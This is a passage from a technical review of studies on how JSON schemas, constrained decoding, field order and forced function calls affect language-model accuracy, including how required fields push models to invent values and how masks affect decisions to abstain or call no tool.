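The same distinction applies to the order of fields in a schema. If "confidence" comes before "answer", and the model writes no reasoning trace first, it can estimate only its chance of answering correctly. If "confidence" comes between "answer" and "explanation", the model can judge a specific answer but has no written reasoning to check. The forced forecasts were of this second kind. Their confidence barely differed from confidence stated after reasoning, which suggests that even the later figure mostly reflected the difficulty of the question. Sarfati and colleagues likewise observed that stated confidence tracked difficulty and gave little indication of whether reasoning would change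 the answer.

When confidence is read from token probabilities instead of stated by the model, a preceding reasoning trace can inflate it. *The Cost of Reasoning (2026)* found that, in models that process both images and text, reasoning raised the probability of the final answer whether or not it was correct. Once a trace has reached a conclusion, the answer that repeats it is easy to predict. Similarly, the reasoning models in Kumaran's experiments often gave their final option a probability close to 1. For two of the question sets, Kumaran therefore cut the trace at 95% of its length and read the option probabilities there.

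## Controlled comparisons of structured and free-form answers

Software that needs JSON usually requires the model to put its reasoning and its answer into named fields, not just give an option letter or a percentage. Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether this makes the answers worse. Those who find that it does also disagree about whether the loss comes from requesting the format in the prompt or from enforcing it during generation.

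### The study that opened the dispute

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on reasoning and classification. The reasoning tasks were GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems; Last Letter, in which the model joins the last letters of several names; and Shuffled Objects, in which it tracks a series of swaps. Each model answered in free text, in a format requested in the prompt, and in JSON mode, which guarantees valid JSON. In a fourth condition, the model answered in free text and then converted its answer to the requested format. The team used nine prompt wordings and had another model extract the final answers, so that unusual phrasing would not count as an error.

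JSON mode scored lowest in most cases on the reasoning tasks. On classification it was competitive and sometimes came first. Gemini 1.5 Flash became much better at choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suspect that JSON mode narrowed the range of possible answers, but they did not test this. A mode that only guarantees valid syntax would not rule out any disease.

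The order of the fields caused part of the loss on reasoning tasks. On Last Letter, every JSON-mode response from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reason, while the free-text prompts asked for reasoning first. That comparison therefore reflects the effect of reasoning before answering more than the effect of JSON. Invalid JSON also lowered scores. Claude 3 Haiku scored 86.5% on GSM8K in free text, 87.0% when asked simply for JSON, and 23.4% when the prompt also specified the fields. About 60% of its JSON outputs on GSM8K could not be parsed.

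The paper concludes that stricter constraints generally harm reasoning more, but its results for GPT-4o mini, which also supported enforcing a full schema, do not fit that pattern.

| GPT-4o mini | Free text | Format requested | JSON mode | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.6% | 87.2% | 87.0% | 91.7% |
| Shuffled Objects | 82.9% | 81.5% | 76.4% | 81.8% |
| Last Letter | 83.1% | 84.7% | 76.0% | 86.1% |

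The enforced schema is the strictest of these conditions, yet it scored at least as well as the format request on all three tasks and 5 to 10 points above JSON mode. JSON mode may have scored lower because, unlike schema enforcement, it does not preserve field order.

According to Nguyen and colleagues, a 2024 reply by the software company dottxt objected that the comparison between constrained and unconstrained answers was unfair. An earlier paper from the same team, *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026), lists specific mistakes in the prompts. Two versions of the Shuffled Objects prompt listed seven options but described them as "four". The wording of the format instructions changed from task to task, and some worked examples came from an unrelated task. These mistakes make the absolute scores less trustworthy. However, the miscounted options don't explain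 the gap between free-text and JSON scores, because both kinds of prompt used the same task description.

### Separating the request from enforcement

*The Format Tax*, by Lee and colleagues, compared matched runs with and without enforcement to measure the two drawbacks separately. The team tested six open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) and four closed ones on competition maths, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. They asked for answers in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, with a reasoning section before the answer. They wrote three prompts for each format. One described the grammar, one gave examples and one did both. A right answer counted even if the model broke the format.

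The table shows average accuracy over the three tasks, and how it changed from the free-form baseline.

| Model | Free-form accuracy | Change with request only | Change with request and enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
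| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano (closed) | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano (closed) | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (closed) | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (closed) | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

For the open models, the team ran 144 comparisons with free-form answers, one for each combination of model, task and format, with and without enforcement. Accuracy fell significantly in 72 and rose significantly in 4. Chance alone would produce about four significant results in each direction, which could explain the gains but not 72 losses. Losses were most common in maths, where 40 of 48 comparisons showed a significant drop. On the science questions, only 7 of 48 showed any significant effect.

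With the fullest prompt, asking for a structured format lowered the open models' accuracy by 3.9 points on average. Enforcing the format lowered it by a further 1.6 points, although it raised the share of validly formatted outputs from 56% to 92%.

The losses were larger than these averages on competition maths in JSON, the most common format. Asking for JSON lowered the six open models' scores by 6.6 points on average, and enforcing it lowered them by another 4.3. For SmolLM3, enforcement roughly doubled the loss, from 11.9 to 22.8 points. The conclusion that enforcement adds little holds on average across formats and tasks, but less well for maths in JSON.

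Lee and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy from requesting a structured format mainly to shorter reasoning. Structured responses were shorter than free-form ones on 71% of questions, with a median difference of 162 tokens over all questions. When the format changed a response's length most, in either direction, more than 40% of previously right answers became wrong. Overall, about 25% became wrong, whether or not the format was enforced. That figure overstates the format's effect because the models sampled one answer per question at a high randomness setting, so some right answers would also have become wrong on a second free-form attempt.

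The exceptions also suggest that the accuracy differences depend on whether the model reasons before answering. On logic puzzles, Nemotron's free-form responses opened with a table, which the model filled in before it had finished reasoning. The separate reasoning field in the JSON format made it work through the clues first and raised its accuracy by 8.4 points. OLMo 3.1 guessed without any reasoning in 16% of its free-form puzzle answers, and the required reasoning field prevented this.

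Three of the four closed models lost almost no accuracy when the prompt only requested a format. But GPT-5.4 nano did badly when the software enforced any format other than JSON. With XML enforced, its maths accuracy fell by 59 points, and it filled the answer field with text such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." On one identical prompt with XML enforced, it scored 29.5%, while its predecessor, GPT-5 nano, scored 86.7%. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model for structured output mainly in JSON. The same requests without enforcement lowered its maths accuracy by at most a few points, which shows that enforcement alone can cause a severe loss.

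### Two results that disagree about enforcement

Nguyen and colleagues argue that enforcement does no harm if the prompt and the accepted format stay the same. This agrees with their theorem about masking an answer after fixed reasoning, but their JSON experiments test a broader case, in which the mask also covers the reasoning field. They tested ten open models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters on school maths, Last Letter, a harder eight-name version of Last Letter, and problems from the 2026 AIME mathematics competition.

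Enforcement matched or improved accuracy in nearly every comparison, often by a wide margin. However, answers the software could not parse counted as wrong, even if a person could read them. The table shows GSM8K results for JSON with a reasoning field. Dividing overall accuracy by the share of outputs that parsed gives the accuracy of the parsed answers alone.

| Model | Outputs parsed, no enforcement | Accuracy, no enforcement | Accuracy of parsed answers only | Accuracy with enforcement |
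|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.2% | 0% | – | 86.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.7% | 42.1% | 71.7% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 56.7% | 90.6% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.7% | 85.3% | 88.2% | 88.3% |

For the last three models, accuracy with enforcement is almost identical to the accuracy of the answers that parsed without it. Enforcement seems to have made more answers parseable without changing the accuracy of those that parsed. It changed little where outputs already parsed. For example, Qwen3-8B scored 75.6% in JSON on the original Last Letter task both with and without enforcement.

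Nguyen and colleagues also separated the effect of enforcing a format from the effect of restricting which answers are permitted. Requiring an answer of exactly four letters raised Qwen3-8B's score on Last Letter from 75.6% to 79.6%. When Llama 3 8B reasoned freely and only its final answer was constrained, enforcing the format left its score unchanged at 53.6%, while the four-letter rule raised it to 71.0%. Many of the corrected answers had contained copying errors. One model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but answered "oya", and the length rule restored the missing letter. Using such a rule requires knowing reliably in advance what a valid answer looks like.

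Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, reached the opposite conclusion about enforcement. The book reports tests of three open models on 200 GSM8K problems, with five random seeds and reasoning traces switched off.

| Model | Free-form | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

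The request improved two models' scores and lowered Llama's by 3.4 points. Enforcement then lowered Qwen's score by 1.2 points, gpt-oss's by 4.4 and Llama's by 25.3. Verma describes the gpt-oss result as noisy, and a 1.2-point difference on 200 problems is small enough to ignore, so the evidence against enforcement comes mostly from Llama.

In Verma's first attempt, Qwen3-8B scored only 27.2% in free form because its reasoning was still turned on and reached the token limit before the answer. An experimenter who did not know that the model normally scores above 90% might have mistaken this for a large effect of format.

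### What could explain the clash

| | Lee and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues | Verma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Competition maths, science, logic | School and competition maths, joining letters | School maths |
| Token choice | Random sampling | Mostly greedy | Five seeds |
| Right answer in a broken format | Counts | Does not count | Rule not stated |
| Effect of enforcement | 1.6-point loss on average | No change or a gain | Loss of 1.2 to 25.3 points |

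How invalid outputs are scored can explain most of the disagreement between Lee and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues. In Lee and colleagues' data, enforcing the format lowered accuracy from 57.3% to 55.7% but raised the share of validly formatted outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%. If invalid outputs were marked wrong, and right answers were equally likely in valid and invalid outputs, accuracy would be about 32% without enforcement (0.557 × 57.3%) and 51% with it (0.922 × 55.7%). For the same responses, enforcement would then raise measured accuracy by about 19 points instead of lowering it by 1.6.

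The way the software picks tokens also matters. Under greedy decoding, a mask can hardly worsen the answers of models that already follow the format. Lee and colleagues sampled at random, which gives the mask more chances to change the reasoning.

The effect of asking for a structured answer probably depends on how difficult the task is. Asking for JSON raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 4.2 points in Verma's test on school maths and lowered it by 9.1 points in Lee and colleagues' test on competition maths. School problems are easy enough for an 8-billion-parameter model that the format can do little harm, and a field for reasoning may even help it organise a short solution.

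None of this explains Llama 3.1's loss of 25.3 points. A general weakness of the model family is unlikely to be the cause, since the closely related Llama 3 8B scored 71.8% with enforced JSON in Nguyen and colleagues' tests, compared with 55.2% for Llama 3.1 on the same set of problems in Verma's. Enforcing a schema doesn't always hurt Llama 3.1 either. In Verma's tool-call tests, the model produced valid JSON every time even without enforcement, and adding enforcement changed its accuracy by 0.0 points. Those calls require choosing a function and filling in its arguments, with little step-by-step working.

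The difference therefore more likely comes from how the prompt and schema affected the model's reasoning. This is hard to check because Verma's chapter prints neither. Qwen's 93.9% suggests that the schema left room for reasoning, since a model of its size would struggle to score so high without reasoning first. Llama may have used that room poorly, as GPT-5.4 nano did when it filled its XML fields with placeholder text. A grammar can require a reasoning field but can't ensure that the reasoning in it is useful. Comparing the length of Llama's written reasoning with and without enforcement would test this explanation.

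### Answer first or reasoning first

Asking for the same content in two orders isolates the effect of field order. *Thinking Out of Order* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,000 problems that required the model to find three or four numbers hidden in a long passage and combine them in a formula. The prompt asked for both reasoning and an answer, and varied which came first.

Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary model that writes from left to right, scored 91.8% on GSM8K when it reasoned first and 29.4% when it answered first.

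The researchers compared it with LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model. LLaDA starts with a response made entirely of blanks. At each step, it predicts all the blanks, keeps the predictions with the highest confidence and blanks out the rest. The answer can therefore come first in the text even if it is among the last parts the model fills in. LLaDA scored 69.0% with reasoning first and 57.3% with the answer first, a relative fall of 17%, which is more than the 14% limit given in the paper's abstract.

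The timing of the answer supports this account. For simple sums, LLaDA fixed its answer after about 10 of 256 steps. For the hardest formula, it did so at about step 203, although it got almost none of those problems right. When the researchers made LLaDA fill in the blanks from left to right, its accuracy with the answer first fell to 47.2%, a relative fall of 26% from its score with reasoning first. Forcing the order thus lowered LLaDA's accuracy, but much less than it lowered Qwen's.

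Diffusion models are not always this robust. Dream, a diffusion model built from the weights of a left-to-right model, lost 46% of its accuracy on GSM8K when it had to answer first, while LLaDA lost about 4%. The models differ in both training and architecture, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much each contributes. The comparison within Qwen avoids this problem and is the clearest evidence that answering first can greatly reduce accuracy on problems that need intermediate steps.

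### Forced function calls

An application that requires a function call can make a model answer first without telling it to. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) compared several ways of getting structured output from GPT-4o mini on 100 of the hardest problems in a competition maths collection.

| GPT-4o mini | Accuracy | Typical length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form reasoning | 60% | 752 |
| JSON mode | 51% | 436 |
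| Detailed JSON requested in the prompt | 34% | 852 |
| Forced function call | 10% | 328 |

The fall to 10% was statistically significant, but the 9-point gap between free-form answers and JSON mode was not. A model that must call a function starts by writing the arguments, so any working has to go inside them. When GPT-4o mini could choose whether to call the function, it did so on only 8 of the 100 problems and scored 57%. When it could reason in one turn and call the function in a later one, it scored 59%. The function call therefore did not reduce accuracy if the model could write something before it.

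Given the choice, GPT-4o, by contrast, wrote text and called the function in the same response on 70 of 100 problems. It scored 57%, about the same as in free form. Its accuracy fell much more, from 56.3% to 17.0%, when the prompt asked for JSON containing only the answer. Adding a single reasoning field brought accuracy back to 58.7%. GPT-4o mini lost only about 5 points with the answer-only request, but nothing enforced that format, so GPT-4o mini may have written its working anyway.

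The detailed JSON instructions were more than twenty times as long as those for free-form answers, so their length could also have lowered scores. To separate the two effects, Fan wrote a long prose version that asked for the same steps without requiring a format. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88.7% with the short instructions, 80.7% with the long prose ones and 52.5% with JSON. GPT-4o mini scored 62.3%, 53.7% and 34.3%. Longer instructions account for some of the drop, but most of it appeared only when JSON was required.

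The immediate cause of Haiku's lower JSON score was a limit of 2,048 tokens, which cut off 49% of its JSON responses. Raising the limit to 8,192 lifted its accuracy to 84.0%, within 5 points of its free-form score. GPT-4o mini never hit the limit, and extra space raised its score by only 2 points. Fan proposes that writing valid JSON and solving the problem compete for a model's limited capacity, which would explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% in every format. However, when Fan repeated the detailed-JSON test on Sonnet, it scored 60% and 63%, down from 93% in an earlier batch. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's service, but whatever the cause, it weakens the claim that strong models are unaffected by format.

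Most of this evidence concerns calculation and logic. MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions on law, physics and philosophy, comes closest to testing factual recall. When asked for detailed JSON, GPT-4o mini scored 19 points lower on it and GPT-4o 11 points lower, while Haiku and Sonnet scored 1 to 2 points higher. Haiku's average combines a gain of 15 points on law, where the format prompted it to weigh each option, with a loss of 13 on physics, where it had to derive the answer. Even these questions mix knowledge with reasoning, so one cannot assume the same losses on short closed-book questions.

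### Letting the model reason before it formats

Putting a reasoning field before the answer field is the simplest remedy. It needs only one response, but software must enforce the field order because a model may otherwise swap the fields, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. This remedy can recover much of the accuracy lost to an answer-only format, as it did with GPT-4o, but it does not always restore free-form accuracy. The open models in *The Format Tax* had a reasoning section and still lost several points. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 8B scored 2% on Last Letter when it had to reason inside enforced JSON and about 71% when it reasoned in free text, although Qwen3-8B did slightly better inside JSON.

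Formatting the answer in a separate call keeps the format request out of the reasoning. The model first answers the question in plain text. A second call then gives the model that answer and asks for the same content in JSON, with or without enforcing the format. Lee and colleagues found that this significantly improved accuracy over a single structured response in 42 of 72 comparisons and significantly lowered it in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. Turning on a reasoning trace raised accuracy more on average, by 9.2 points, but significantly lowered it in 11 comparisons. The second call takes time and roughly doubles the number of tokens. It can also introduce copying errors, which Tam and colleagues saw with Llama 3 8B.

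Fan tested a version that fits into one response by telling the model to think first and then write JSON. Haiku recovered about 80% of the accuracy it had lost, and GPT-4o mini about 87%. GPT-4o scored higher than it had with free-form answers, probably because the two-stage instructions themselves helped. This version relies on the model to keep the two stages separate.

*Thinking Before Constraining* introduces a method called In-Writing, which keeps them apart in software:

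1. The model writes its reasoning without any mask.
2. The software watches for a trigger, normally the token with which the model would end its response.
3. When the trigger appears, the software leaves it out and switches on the constraints.
4. The model, which can still draw on all of its reasoning, writes the JSON and stops when the object is complete.

The choice of trigger affects accuracy. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by more than 30% when an opening brace could also switch on the constraints, compared with using the end token alone. A brace can appear in the middle of a calculation, and the mask then cuts the reasoning short.

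When only the end token triggered the constrained step, Llama 3 8B scored 77.9% on GSM8K and 39.2% on Shuffled Objects. When the model reasoned freely and a second model extracted the answer, the scores were 74.7% and 27.0%. The constrained method added only 5 to 20 tokens. Both approaches start from identical reasoning, so the gains come from extracting the answer more reliably. In one example, the model concluded that Bob was dancing with Helga but did not name the option, and the constrained step converted "Helga" to "A".

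The paper also reports a 29-point gain over constrained decoding for Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, from 48.9% to 77.9%. The lower score and its standard deviation are identical to those Tam and colleagues report for a schema described in the prompt, so the score may not measure enforcement. When the team later enforced JSON themselves, the same model scored 71.8% without the trigger and 77.8% with it. This 6-point gap is the better estimate of how much delaying the constraints helps this model.

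Reddy and colleagues propose drafting before constraining, a method that combines free reasoning with guaranteed structure in two calls. The model first writes an unconstrained draft. The software then adds the draft to the context, and the same model or a smaller one writes the final output under a mask from the first token. Across six models and four sets of reasoning problems, 43.5% of outputs were both correct and valid, compared with 32.9% for masking without a draft. On GSM8K, the share rose from 15.2% to 39.0% for a 1-billion-parameter model and from 49.4% to 73.9% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

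Nguyen and colleagues isolated the effect of the mask at this stage by formatting the same finished reasoning with and without constraints. On GSM8K, constraints on the format and type of answer raised accuracy slightly for all nine models tested, by 0.6 to 3.1 points.

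## Tests where the right output is an empty field or no action

The tasks in those comparisons all had an answer to find. Software that fills in forms or calls tools also receives inputs for which the right output is a blank field or no call. The theorem that masking cannot lower accuracy assumes the constraint allows the correct answer, and a required field can violate that assumption without causing a visible error.

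### A date the document does not contain

Suppose a program reads invoices into a schema with a required field "due_date", which must hold a date, and one invoice has no due date. Once the model has written the field name, the schema allows only a date, so every output is valid but contains an invented date. If the schema also allows null, the model can leave the field empty, but whether it does depends on its probabilities before masking. The table shows two hypothetical models. Each gives the remaining 0.10 of probability to tokens that both versions of the schema forbid.

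| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of null before masking | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Probability of starting a date before masking | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Invented dates, null forbidden | 100% | 100% |
| Invented dates, null allowed, random sampling | 33% | 78% |
| Invented dates, null allowed, greedy decoding | 0% | 100% |

With null allowed, Model A starts a date with probability 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.60), or 33%. Allowing null therefore prevents most of its errors, or all of them under greedy decoding. It does little for Model B, which would usually have invented a date anyway. It can also lead a model to leave the field empty on invoices that do contain a date.

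Some developers specify a placeholder instead. The prompt in *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for extracting data from images, requires the model to write "#" in a required text field it cannot fill, and to choose the first listed value in a field with fixed options. Software that reads the output can recognise "#" as a placeholder, but it cannot tell whether the model chose the first listed value as a default or because it matched the image.

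### Direct tests of an option to abstain

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested thirteen models on forty social media posts that showed like and reply counts but not the replies themselves. The models were asked to describe how people were reacting, so any specific description was invented. They answered in prose, in JSON that accepted "insufficient_evidence" or null, or in JSON that required a sentiment from a fixed list, several themes and a typical reaction. The table shows how often seven of the models invented a reaction.

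| Model | Prose | JSON, abstention allowed | JSON, all fields required |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 behaved like Model A, and Llama like Model B. The nine open-weight models invented reactions in 65% to 100% of their prose answers, so required fields could not make them much worse. Usman's claim that the form itself causes hallucination fits GPT-5.5 much better than it fits these models. Haiku scored 0% with required fields because it broke the format every time and explained in prose why it could not fill in the fields. Opus refused in 39 of 53 trials.

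Constrained decoding prevents such refusals. Usman ran five open-weight models with it, and they invented reactions in 98% to 100% of trials when they had no option to abstain and in 100% when they had one. In 200 trials, they never abstained on the fields for sentiment, themes or typical reaction, but they abstained 12 times on the field for level of controversy.

The type of field also matters. In a second test, GPT-5.5 filled in support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed. It chose a customer mood from the fixed list in all 20 trials, but it never invented a customer quote, because it could write "no quote available" in the text field.

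An abstention option worked much better in a test on real documents. In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) asked eight open-weight models to list items such as the requests in an email or the medications in a case report. Of the 558 documents, 105 contained nothing to list. The table shows how often the models listed something anyway, not counting placeholders.

| Schema, for documents with nothing to list | Lists with at least one entry |
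|---|---|
| No minimum length | 34.9% |
| Minimum of one entry, shown in the prompt | 42.3% |
| Minimum of one entry, enforced | 82.4% |
| Minimum of one entry, enforced, "N/A" allowed | 30.0% |

The models in this test usually listed nothing when the schema allowed it, whereas Usman's open-weight models usually invented a reaction even when answering in prose. Barali and Paudel also told the models when to write "N/A". Together, the two studies suggest that an option to abstain preserves a model's tendency to abstain but does not create one.

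Allowing "N/A" helped less when a document contained some items but fewer than the required three or five. Enforcing the minimum raised the share of lists with too many entries from 34.5% to 90.1%, and allowing "N/A" lowered it only to 51.0%. Most of the extra entries were text from the document that wasn't the kind of item requested. One model, for example, listed the sign-off "Thanks, Alan" as a request. Checking that each entry occurs in the document would therefore miss many of these errors.

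Automatic retries made the problem worse. When a model returned fewer items than an unenforced minimum, the researchers sent it the validation error, as some software libraries do. Among the retried answers, the share of Qwen3.5-9B's lists with too many entries rose from 10% to 69%.

Allowing a model to abstain can also keep it from giving right answers. Telling the models that fewer items were acceptable removed the padding effect on average, but it raised the share of real items they missed from 17.0% to 24.3%. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) added an "Unknown" option to questions from several collections. One model chose it on 42% of the questions in a logic collection and 0.2% in a science collection. The paper also tested synonyms and random words in place of "Unknown", and it attributes the effect to the extra option itself rather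 than to its meaning. A fair test of a nullable field therefore needs documents that contain the value as well as documents that lack it.

Permission to abstain is a separate design choice from the format, since the same JSON object can allow or forbid an empty value. GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in none of the trials when an empty value was allowed and in all of them when it was forbidden.

A fixed list with no "unknown" may also affect how a model diagnoses its own mistakes, although the evidence is weak. Zhou (2026), in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, had Qwen3-8B explain why an answer had failed and then try again. The model either wrote the diagnosis as free text or used constrained decoding, which made it choose one of five error types. Accuracy on 100 questions was 50% with free text and 38% with the list (p = 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance).

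With the list, the model's first diagnosis was a formatting error in 96 of 100 cases. Some of these diagnoses may have been right, because the scorer required an exact match and rejected "Three" where the expected answer was "three centuries". Zhou also selected the questions based on the free-text version's results, including 55 that it had solved on a retry, which favours that version. No condition offered "unknown" as an error type, so the experiment did not test whether that option would help.

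### Declining to call a tool

A program that routes requests to tools must pick the right tool or, if none is suitable, call nothing. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested how constrained decoding affects the second decision. (This is Janghoon Lee, who was not involved in *The Format Tax*.) The test used 200 user requests, each in two versions. One offered ten tools including the right one, and the other offered ten unsuitable tools, so the right answer was "None". Three Qwen3 models answered in English and Korean under three conditions with identical prompts:

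1. The model wrote freely, up to 256 tokens.
2. The model wrote freely, but the software stopped it at the end of the first line.
3. The software also masked everything except the ten tool names and "None".

Comparing the first two conditions gives the effect of the early stop, and comparing the last two gives the effect of the mask. In a study with only the first and third conditions, both effects would appear to come from the mask.

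| Model and language | "None" correct: free | "None" correct: stopped | "None" correct: masked | Right tool: free | Right tool: masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | 65.0% | 59.0% | 35.5% | 26.0% | 43.0% |
| 0.6B, Korean | 64.0% | 44.0% | 63.5% | 18.5% | 38.5% |
| 1.7B, English | 77.0% | 74.5% | 50.5% | 33.8% | 45.0% |
| 1.7B, Korean | 73.0% | 61.5% | 48.5% | 30.9% | 41.0% |
| 4B, English | 57.0% | 57.0% | 48.2% | 12.9% | 72.5% |
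| 4B, Korean | 58.2% | 57.7% | 59.7% | 6.0% | 68.7% |

Compared with free writing, the masked condition significantly lowered abstention accuracy in four of the six cases, by 8.8 to 29.5 points, and never significantly raised it. It improved tool choice in every case. For the smallest model in Korean, the early stop lowered abstention accuracy by 20.0 points and the mask raised it by 19.5, so a study comparing only free writing with the masked condition would have found almost no effect.

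Lee then asked whether the mask had improved the models' decisions or only made their answers readable. Compared with the stopped condition, the mask turned 698 wrong answers into a correct "None". In 545 of these cases (78%), the model had given no readable answer, so the mask mostly repaired malformed output. The other 153 answers had been readable but wrong, so the mask also improved some decisions. However, the accuracy figures imply that it turned nearly 1,200 correct abstentions into errors.

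When no tool was suitable, the two smaller models named one 17 to 24 percentage points more often with the mask than in free writing. This was the main harm to those models. The 4B model did not show this increase. Its free answers often named several tools, which the scorer marked wrong, and the mask forced it to name just one.

To measure how much probability the mask removed, Lee recorded the most likely first tokens in the stopped condition and added up the probabilities of those the mask would forbid. This sum estimates one minus the feasible mass, and it is slightly low because the recorded tokens covered about 98% of the total probability. On average, the mask removed between 0.38 and 0.75 of the probability, depending on the model and language.

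In the two larger models, the mask was more likely to break a correct abstention when it removed more probability. There was no clear relationship in the smallest model. The mask removed more probability in Korean than in English for every model, but it did not break more Korean abstentions, contrary to Lee's preregistered prediction.

The prompts did not use the chat format these models normally expect. Using that format cut the smallest model's share of unreadable free answers in English from 48.5% to 1.8%, which would leave a mask much less to repair. All three models are small, and the tests used only one serving system. However, *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) found a similar loss in another model, Qwen2.5-3B. When no tool was suitable, restricting the model to a list of tool names and "None" lowered its accuracy from 83.6% to 60.9%.

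A constraint can also stop a model from acting when it should. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (Li, Zhang and Lv, 2026) found that several models stopped calling tools when the software enforced a JSON schema on their replies. The schema blocked the characters that begin a tool call, so the models could only write an answer. The models called tools again when the software applied the schema only after the tool calls.

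### Rejected schemas and wrong values

A schema that allows the right output doesn't help if the provider rejects the schema. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on extracting data from 35 PDF documents, first with the schema in the prompt and then with each provider's structured-output mode. The share of valid outputs fell from 107 of 210 (51%) to 77 of 210 (37%) with the structured-output modes, which are meant to guarantee validity.

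Most of the fall came from the résumé schema, which all three providers rejected in structured mode, eliminating 26 valid outputs. On the other schemas, the number of valid outputs fell only from 81 to 77 of 168. The two Claude models lost all seven of their valid outputs for research papers. For the GPT and Gemini models, the number of valid outputs excluding résumés rose slightly, from 64 to 67 of 112.

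Enforcement had mixed effects on content accuracy. Ferguson and colleagues measured the share of fields each model filled correctly, counting every field of an invalid output as wrong. On credit agreements, GPT-5's score fell from 86.9% to 70.0% with enforcement. They suggest that enforcement may have distracted the model from the document, but two invalid outputs out of ten would have lowered the score by about as much. On research papers, GPT-5.2's score rose from 6.2% to 51.0% and GPT-5's from 0% to 32.3%, mainly because almost none of their outputs had been valid without enforcement.

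One benchmark called ExtractBench distinguishes missing values from hallucinated ones in its scoring. Another with the same name, *ExtractBench* (2026), credits a correct null and counts an invented value as an error.

### Valid objects with wrong content

Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, tested four open models as restaurant ordering agents on 300 requests, with the same JSON schema either requested or enforced. The schema's status field let a model accept an order, ask for clarification or reject it as unsafe. An unsafe acceptance meant accepting an order the restaurant should not process, for example because it conflicted with an allergy or included an unavailable item.

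| Model | Correct, requested | Correct, enforced | Unsafe acceptance, requested | Unsafe acceptance, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 83.0% | 81.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 31.3% | 30.7% | 15.0% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.7% | 36.0% | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.0% | 2.0% | 45.0% | 41.7% |

Enforcing the schema made little difference to the overall share of correct responses and significantly reduced unsafe acceptances by Llama and Gemma, so enforcement doesn't always make decisions worse. The changes were larger for some types of order. With enforcement, Llama's accuracy fell from 97% to 77% on orders that conflicted with a dietary requirement, but rose by 20 points or more on unavailable items and unavailable extras.

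Every enforced output matched the schema, but some were wrong. When asked for two vegan bowls, "only one with avocado", Qwen3 ordered avocado in both. Gemma accepted an order for satay noodles from a customer with a peanut allergy.

In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) counted such errors separately in three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, using simple arithmetic, logic and similar tasks. The schema had room only for the answer, so some of the damage may have occurred because the models couldn't write out their reasoning.

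| Result | JSON requested | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and correct | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid but wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |
| Invalid | 38.5% | 0.0% |

Enforcement greatly increased the share of valid outputs, but the share that were both valid and correct hardly changed. When correct answers in invalid outputs are also counted, accuracy fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. The main effect was to make errors harder to detect, because software can catch an invalid output and retry it or pass it to a person, but it will act on a valid wrong one. Developers therefore need to count valid, correct, and valid but wrong outputs separately.

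Enforcement lowered the accuracy of the two Qwen models but raised SmolLM2's, which had often failed to write valid JSON. Ray's "constraint tax" records only losses, so SmolLM2's gain appears as a tax of zero.

Ray found a larger loss when a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model filled in calendar requests. All 200 outputs were valid both with and without enforcement, but enforcement lowered the share with the right details from 91.5% to 48.0%. Nearly all the errors were in the duration, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

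Masking alone cannot explain this loss, because the model's outputs were already valid and the mask had almost nothing to remove. Something else probably differed between the two conditions. For instance, the grammar may have imposed a field order or spacing style that the validity check ignored. Ray also found that SmolLM2's accuracy depended on which serving software enforced the schema.

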